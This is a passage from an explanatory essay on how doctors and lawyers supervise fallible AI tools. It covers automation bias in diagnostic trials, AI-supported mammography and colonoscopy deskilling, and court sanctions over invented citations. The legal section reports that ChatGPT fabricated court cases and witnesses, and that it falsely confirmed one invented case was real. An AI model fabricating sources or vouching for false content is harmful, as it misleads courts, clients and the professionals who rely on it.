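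Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own choice. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong. The physicians got no feedback and were told not to look anything up.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. There was no comparison group that reconsidered each question without seeing CORA's answer, so some of the gain could have come from second thoughts. Probably little of it did, because all 110 corrections came on questions that CORA had answered correctly, and physicians corrected none of the 44 decisions in which their first answer and CORA's were both wrong.

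### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

A rise in average accuracy can hide a habit of giving up right answers. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed in 2023:

adoption of correct advice = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer / all cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right

resistance to wrong advice = right answers kept / all cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong

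The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). A doctor who always copied the AI would score 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse, so the physicians were clearly using some judgment. They still missed about a third of the chances to benefit and followed about a third of the bad advice.

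These averages conceal a large difference, which depends on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw support, they followed CORA more often, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 77% of its correct advice and 65% of its wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two. Chanda and colleagues suggest this happens because a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

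It was still reasonable to take a supporting passage seriously. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. In the column without support, physicians kept 23 right answers by resisting CORA, but the same caution led them to reject correct advice 33 times. CORA was right twice as often as the physician in the cases counted in that column.

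### How firm the citation finding is

The two resistance figures are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. If five of the 15 physicians who gave up a right answer had kept it, resistance with perceived support would have been 57% instead of 35%.

It is harder to say whether the passages caused the physicians to give in, because the physicians themselves judged what counted as support. A physician's doubt about her own answer may have led her both to read more into a passage and to change her mind more readily. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. This favours a causal effect, but those participants were not experts, and they only reported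 how much they trusted the answers. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the passages separately.

Chanda and colleagues also reason that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. This assumes the answer key was right. The questions came from existing exam collections, and if a guideline had changed since an exam, a physician who followed the passage may have had the better answer.

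CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model than the leading ones. A clinic can run it on its own computers, which keeps patient data in the building and prevents unannounced updates that would make users' knowledge of the model out of date. The counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. GPT-5 with the same search system scored 93.0% on the larger set from which the trial's questions came, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. However, the trial used only questions for which the search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set. A better model would give wrong advice less often, but the trial cannot show whether doctors would be any better at resisting the wrong advice it still gave.

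### A more accurate tool in lung pathology

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors with an AI tool that was seldom wrong. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou examined digital slides from 658 lung cases. For each case they answered one of four questions, such as whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ. Every pathologist read every case in two rounds four weeks apart, once with the AI's answer and once without. The tool showed only its answer, with no sources or indication of confidence.

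The AI was right 97.7% of the time, and it raised the pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. In the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 93 times (77.5%). This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias because three of the four questions had only two possible answers, so any pathologist who answered one of them wrongly would automatically match a wrong AI. In 81 of the 93 readings, the same pathologist had also misdiagnosed the case without the AI. In the other 12, which were 0.2% of all readings, the pathologist was right without the AI but made the same mistake as the AI when shown its answer.

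Guo and colleagues did not calculate the two reliance measures, but their counts make it possible.

| | Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| Doctors with AI | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| AI alone, same decisions | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Adoption of correct advice | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 473 of 797 (59.3%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 22 of 34 (64.7%) |
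| Right answers lost to wrong advice, per 1,000 decisions | 23 | 2 |

The pathologists lost a tenth as many right answers because they saw wrong advice less often, not because they were better at resisting it. A hospital that counted only the harm might think its doctors were more vigilant than they were.

The comparison is rough because the dermatologists changed an answer they had just given, while the pathologists gave two answers weeks apart, and half of the pathologists saw the AI's answer in the first round. The pathologists' readings also varied for reasons unrelated to bad advice. In 20 cases, a pathologist who was right without the AI was wrong with it, even though the AI was right.

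The pathologists never saw how confident the model was in each answer, which could have helped them. Guo and colleagues later sorted the cases by the model's confidence and found that all of its mistakes fell among the 242 cases where it was least confident. It was right on the other 416, but the pathologists still got about 6% of their readings of those cases wrong. If they had accepted all the model's answers in that group and changed nothing else, their overall accuracy would have been about 95%. This pattern is useful because software can show the model's confidence for each case. But Guo and colleagues chose the cut-offs after the fact, so someone would first have to confirm the pattern on new cases, including cases from other hospitals. The pathologists' own hospital had supplied slides for training the model, and on one task, telling primary from metastatic tumours in surgical specimens,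 the model did noticeably worse on cases from two outside centres.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

In both trials the doctors did better with the AI than they did alone, but worse than the AI alone. The dermatologists ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. The ratio of these shares is about 3.2, and by the formula for joint accuracy they needed a ratio of 7 to improve on CORA. For the pathologists the shares were 22% and 7%, which also gives a ratio of about 3.2, but they needed 43 because their tool was more accurate.

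This is the usual result. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find and add new experiments as they appear, puts the gap at 0.35, though the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two recent meta-analyses that instead compared clinicians with and without a language model. Those with one did better on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied widely and publication bias may have inflated it.

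Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was better than people and gains where people were better than the AI. The lung trial, in which the AI was more accurate than the doctors, fits this pattern. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points from the AI and senior ones 4.4, but juniors with the AI (about 88%) still did slightly worse than seniors without it (about 91%). None of the eight doctors matched the AI's overall accuracy, even when shown its answer.

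According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors working with AI on five cognitive tasks. They also noted that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. The trials offer limited support for removing the doctor, because in them someone had already collected the facts and set the question. In a clinic, the doctor has to take the history and examine the patient, and a tool given a wrong account of the patient may produce a wrong answer that no benchmark would reveal.

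### Who answers first

Doctors are often advised to form an opinion before they look at the AI's. This protects them from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees, and keeps them in practice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctors worked on written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis at the start. The other first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system and received the AI's analysis and a comparison of it with their answers.

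Graders who did not know the source of each answer gave the group that saw the AI first an average of 85%. The group that answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% overall was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This trial therefore provides no evidence that answering first made the doctors more accurate, at least with an AI that scored 87% by itself.

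When doctors answered first, their diagnoses influenced the AI's. The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who answers first may therefore think that a second opinion has confirmed hers when the AI is partly repeating it. Nearly all the participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence.

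*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, adding notes from an imaginary doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis. On average, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked from the case alone. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing. Telling the model that the doctor was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three newer models where the researchers tried it. More simply, a hospital can send the AI the case without the doctor's answer and compare their answers afterwards. An individual doctor cannot easily arrange this if the software includes her notes automatically.

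### Whether the doctor can check the evidence

Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the AI could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it. Among doctors who had answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps still fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI, and rose in 52. Training doctors in AI literacy may not be enough either. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians with this training less accurate.

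An older study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), went further and displayed the fault on the screen. Clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 clinicians decided whether each of nine patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI's predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

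In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the normal AI and its explanations and fell by 11.3 points with the biased AI, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), a British charity. The explanations did not reduce the harm, which is striking because some of them showed the deficit plainly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes highlights that showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a highlight shows only where a model looked, and the clinician must still infer that its answer is unreliable and then make the diagnosis herself. Wrong AI suggestions also mislead radiologists who read mammograms.

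A written passage is easier to check than a highlighted image, because a doctor can read it and compare it with the answer. The dermatologists did this for every question and still accepted most of the wrong advice that seemed to have support. Part of the reason may be that a physician who read nothing else was checking CORA's answer against evidence that CORA had selected. Chanda and colleagues propose that developers test designs that warn users when the search went badly, or that distinguish a source proving the answer from one merely sharing its topic. They also suggest making the user complete an explicit check before changing an answer, which the developer would also have to build.

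The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could correct a faulty score because they had information that did not come from the tool. The pathologists in Guangzhou had no such information during the trial, because they and the AI looked at the same ordinary slides. The reference diagnosis for difficult cases drew on further evidence, including stains that identify particular proteins. In normal practice, a pathologist who doubts the AI can order such a stain, but Guo and colleagues propose using the model to reduce these orders. In their data, the model's confident predictions would have made 44.5% of the stains unnecessary and been right 96.6% of the time. In the other 3.4% of these cases, the hospital would have cancelled a test that could have exposed the model's error.

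## Cancer screening with AI in Sweden and Poland

The dermatologists and pathologists answered questions that researchers had set, but researchers in Sweden and Poland followed doctors who used image-reading AI on their own patients. Swedish radiologists found more cancers in mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI and had far less reading to do. After Polish doctors began examining the bowel with AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths on the days without it than they had before. The Swedish result is strong evidence that experts can work well with a fallible tool, while the Polish result is weaker evidence that using one may reduce the skills this work requires.

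### How the Swedish trial divided the work

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because a second reader finds cancers that the first one missed. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to do this. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could pick out the images that most need a second reader. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to either the usual double reading or reading with AI.

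Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described the procedure and the first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, scaled so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without these marks, then switched the marks on. They had instructions to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

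If a tenth of examinations get two readers and the rest get one, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a cut of 45%. Lång and colleagues measured a cut of 44.3% among the first 80,000 women, after counting the meetings where two radiologists discussed difficult cases.

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group despite doing less reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full trial found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

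The people running a screening programme also need to know how many cancers it missed. Researchers estimate this from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% fall was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that, given the saving in work, they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The trial therefore shows that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but does not establish whether it was better.

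Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, where the total is the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93). Some of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years. Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment she never needed. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the mildest type of non-invasive cancer was no more common with AI. This makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were treated needlessly, though only longer follow-up could show how many women benefited.

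### Why this division of labour may work

In the Swedish procedure, a person still reads every image, and the AI's score determines which examinations get a second reader. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same program in which examinations with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found. At the trial's detection rate, the 100 highest-scoring examinations in every 1,000 would contain between five and six cancers, and the other 900 fewer than one. The second reader therefore spends her time on the examinations most likely to show cancer, and because she sees cancers more often, she should be less likely to overlook one.

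A radiologist can easily check the AI's marks by looking at each circled spot on the image and deciding whether it matters. By then she has already formed her own view of the whole image, but that view is not fully independent because the risk score was visible from the start. A low score could make her less careful before she even looks at the image.

The trial compared one whole procedure with another, so it cannot show how much the scores and the marks each contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes other trials that offer limited evidence on this. In South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8%. This suggests that pointing out suspicious areas is useful even when the AI does not allocate readers. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone detected about 98% as many cancers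 as two radiologists did. Much of the Swedish gain may therefore come from the program's accuracy, and less from how people supervised it.

### Why wrong suggestions still mislead radiologists

A 2023 laboratory experiment seems to contradict the Swedish result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, presented as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy fell less, from about 82% to about 46%.

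The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging points out that the experiment had no group that read without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway, so the wrong suggestions may not explain the whole difference. But *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a newer experiment that also found a large effect. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that a typical radiologist caught fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers.

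Both results can be true because the laboratory studies measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while the Swedish trial measures the average over all women. A tool can cause harm whenever it fails and still be worth using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI flags 900 of every 1,000 cancers. A radiologist finds more of those 900 with its help but becomes less likely to find the 100 it misses, so she finds more cancers overall if the gain among the 900 is larger than the loss among the 100.

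| | Found by the radiologist alone | Found by the radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers that the AI flags | 680 | 810 |
| 100 cancers that the AI misses | 60 | 40 |
| All 1,000 cancers | 740 | 850 |

The AI helps the radiologist find 130 cancers she would otherwise have missed, but causes her to miss 20 that she would have found by herself. At these rates, the AI would have to miss about 42% of cancers before it did more harm than good. A screening programme that looked only at the total number of cancers found would not notice the 20 women who would have been better off without the AI.

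The timing of the advice may also matter. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a finished grade, which a busy reader can accept without question. In Sweden, radiologists saw the AI's marks, each with a risk score for the marked area, only after they had read the image. Dratsch wanted to study ways of presenting AI output that encourage critical engagement, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). Holding the marks back is one such way, although no trial has compared it with showing them from the start on the same images.

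The Swedish procedure gives less protection against a cancer when the AI assigns the image a low risk score. Only one radiologist reads that image, it has no marks to prompt a second look, and she knows the score is low. If she misses the cancer, her name is on the report, but the screening programme decided that nobody else would read the image.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists worked with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors in Poland worked without AI after exposure to it. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually remove them. The standard measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which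 they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. Because the centres were taking part in a separate trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore compare colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those done on days without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

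Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of six percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before, but this difference could be due to chance.

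The study showed no loss of skill in finding the most dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that any loss of skill mostly affected the detection of smaller or less advanced growths.

### Other explanations for the fall

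Budzyń and colleagues used existing records from a period when other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer growths. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have tested this explanation.

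The extra patients may also have differed from the earlier ones. Age and sex are easy to adjust for, but the reason for the examination was not recorded in more than a third of cases. If people from the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as careful as before. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expected if those centres had simply started with an unusually good three months.

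The results from days with AI do not settle the matter. The rates would look much the same if heavier workloads or different patients had lowered detection on all days and the AI had made up for part of the loss when it was on. The difference between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it is also small enough to be due to chance.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. This objection is more to the word "deskilling" than to the finding. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to mark something may search less thoroughly without it, while still being able to search well. Patients would suffer either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

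In December 2025, the researchers replied to several letters about their study. They described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for careful trials to determine whether the effect is real. They also repeated a suggestion from the original study that, if the effect is real, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. The doctors in those trials also worked both with and without AI, so exposure to AI may have lowered the results of the group without it.

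The same concern applies in principle to mammography. Each Swedish radiologist rolled a die before a reading session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so the same people read for both groups. If using AI had made them less careful in sessions without it, the trial would have overstated AI's benefit. The published results contain no evidence that this happened, but comparing the two groups could not reveal it.

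### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that looked directly for deskilling. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more. Unlike the Polish measure, this count needs no laboratory confirmation.

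| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the effect may disappear once a doctor no longer uses the system. That would be reassuring for hospitals that give up AI, but most hospitals intend to keep using it.

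The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty range allows a lasting fall of about five percentage points. A loss limited to polyps smaller than five millimetres would not have shown up. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss.

A Japanese study is more comparable to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they kept using AI during the study. Their detection rate without it did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. If continued exposure to AI were enough to cause the decline in Poland, a similar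 decline should have appeared here. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could outweigh a small loss of skill.

Together, these studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among colonoscopists unlikely, but a smaller loss, or one that occurs only under heavy workloads, remains possible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study's low detection rates on days with AI are also not generally shared by other hospitals. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection among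 doctors of every skill level. Because that study measured performance with the system available, it provides little evidence of what the same doctors could do alone.

### When the checker's skill depends on doing the work

Unaided skill matters even in a hospital where the AI is always on, because the endoscopist still has to judge the spots it marks and find any growths it does not mark. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, warned in one of the letters that doctors may start looking for AI markings instead of polyps, and so miss whatever the AI misses.

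Bainbridge's old worry about loss of skill in automated plants now applies even to a doctor who attends to every case. A radiologist with automation bias may see the signs of a cancer and defer to the AI anyway, whereas a doctor who has lost the skill or the habit of searching does not see them. Reminding her that the AI misses flat growths gives her a reason to look for them but does not restore her ability to recognise them.

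A doctor's loss of skill can be hard to notice while the AI is working. Suppose the AI marks 80% of growths and the doctor accepts every correct mark. She would find 70% of growths working alone, and she finds the same share of those the AI misses, so together they find 94%. If her skill falls by a fifth, to 56%, the joint figure falls only to about 91%, but the share of growths that both miss rises from 6% to nearly 9%. A hospital that checks only the joint figure might see nothing wrong. With a better AI, the joint figure would fall by less, but the number of missed growths would increase by the same proportion.

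In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) take a more relaxed view and describe the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and argue that the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

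That condition is hard to meet. Doctors can easily foresee needing their unaided skill in some situations, such as a breakdown. In the Swedish trial, the software failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists read them in the usual way. But when the AI misses a growth, nothing alerts the doctor to the error. She needs her full unaided skill for those examinations, and she cannot tell beforehand which ones they are.

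### Practice, testing and training

van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. This is the obvious remedy if skill fades through lack of practice, but the Polish study gives a reason for doubt. Its endoscopists did almost half of their examinations without AI after the system arrived, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Either AI-free days do not prevent the problem or something other than lost practice caused the fall. No trial has yet shown that scheduled practice preserves detection skills in colonoscopy.

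If AI helps doctors find growths, patients examined on AI-free days receive worse care so that doctors can practise for the sake of future patients. Simulation avoids this problem. So does the Swedish procedure, in which the radiologist practises on every image before she switches on the AI's marks, so the patient still benefits from the AI. This procedure would be harder to use in colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice instead of looking at a mammogram twice.

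Testing can at least show whether there is a problem. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position in December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend tracking measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced. A hospital may consider withdrawing the system if the results are bad. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should record performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a loss that the combined figure hides.

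Such records work better for a department than for one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 examinations from each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the three months before AI was introduced. A test on recorded examinations could be much shorter, because every recording can be chosen to contain a growth. About 120 recordings each time would be enough to detect a fall of a fifth in a doctor's success rate, from 80% to 64%. But a doctor who knows she is being tested will probably search carefully. If the problem is a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, she might pass the test and still miss growths in routine examinations.

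Beginners risk never acquiring the skill. Mori and colleagues say that doctors should have basic competence in endoscopy before they use AI, and 93% of the experts who voted agreed. They make no recommendation on when trainees should start using it, because there is too little evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools randomised trials up to May 2026, shows that AI helps beginners while they use it. The Norwegian trial suggests that they learn little from it. Its less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better without it than they had been at the start. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it could not show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

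A trainee's results with AI are therefore weak evidence of whether she could supervise it. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI, structured assessments and special teaching on growths that are easy to miss. Hospitals could introduce all of these without waiting for better technology, but a trainee cannot arrange them herself.

In mammography, how the work is divided affects how beginners learn. The Swedish trial kept doctors with two years' experience or less away from images that only one person would read. That protects patients, but in a programme that used this procedure for everyone, beginners would read only the highest-scoring tenth of examinations. They would see about as many cancers in 100 images as in nearly 900 unsorted ones, but would get almost no practice with low-scoring images, where cancer is least expected and where they would later have to find it alone.

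## Lawyers who filed invented citations

A lawyer who doubts that a court decision exists can look it up in minutes, whereas an endoscopist cannot easily tell which growths an AI has missed. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements that read just like true ones. In legal work, these have often been citations to decisions that no court made. Lawyers have been warned publicly about this since 2023, and their duty to check what they file is much older. Courts were still sanctioning lawyers for invented citations in November 2026, which suggests that knowing a tool's failures and having clear responsibility are not enough to make experts catch its errors.

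### From an airline claim to a murder appeal

The problem became famous with Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. As Willison recounted in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), a lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases that supported an argument, and it invented several. When the court asked for copies of the cases, he had ChatGPT write the opinions and filed them too. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A colleague had signed the brief without reading the cases. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

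Three years later, the New Mexico Supreme Court found invented evidence in an appeal against a murder conviction. Defence lawyer Stephen Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary" (Scarcella, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, 2026). He later told the justices that he had not checked the summary against the transcript (Olaque, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*, 2026).

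Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that four of the brief's witnesses, including two police officers, did not exist. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Some of the inventions could have hurt the defendant. In one, a man testified that the defendant had threatened him. A defence lawyer who knew the trial record should have found that passage alarming even without suspecting the software.

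In September 2026, the court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects clients, and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It also barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings end. The court struck all the briefs and appointed a public defender, so his client, who is serving a life sentence, had to start the appeal again. The court expects to hear the case in its 2026–2027 term. Aarons admitted that he had not told his client about the false statements or the proceedings against him. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) reports that Aarons had told only the man's family, and only that there was a problem with the brief.

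### What a signature certifies

In civil cases in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law supports her legal arguments (or she has a serious argument for changing it) and evidence supports her factual claims. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (2026), Kearney, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, explains that negligence is enough for a sanction and that judges may punish lawyers "for what they should have known, not just what they knew". At a minimum, lawyers must read the decisions they cite. They may get help with research and drafting, including from AI, but the person who signs remains responsible for checking the filing.

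This is still a duty to take care, not to guarantee the result. A lawyer who reads a difficult decision closely and misjudges it has made a reasonable inquiry. But anyone who looks up a case that does not exist will fail to find it. So for invented cases, a duty to check properly is almost the same as a duty to be right. This is not true for a radiologist, who can look carefully for a thin bleed and still miss it.

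The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form. The rules require lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology and forbid false statements to a court. In July 2024, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applied these rules to generative AI. It advises lawyers to understand a tool's limits and to match the amount of checking to the tool and the task. It also reminds law firm managers to set policies and train staff, and reminds supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to see that juniors and assistants follow the rules.

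### How courts divide blame within a team

Several people often handle the same brief, and each can leave the checking to another, as the Lifetime Well case shows. A New York lawyer asked a new law clerk, who had graduated that year, to help prepare a motion and confirm every citation. The clerk did the research with AI. The New York lawyer and a Philadelphia lawyer both signed the motion without reading the cases. The Philadelphia lawyer was serving as local counsel, a member of the court's bar who vouches for a visiting lawyer. The court found eight defective citations.

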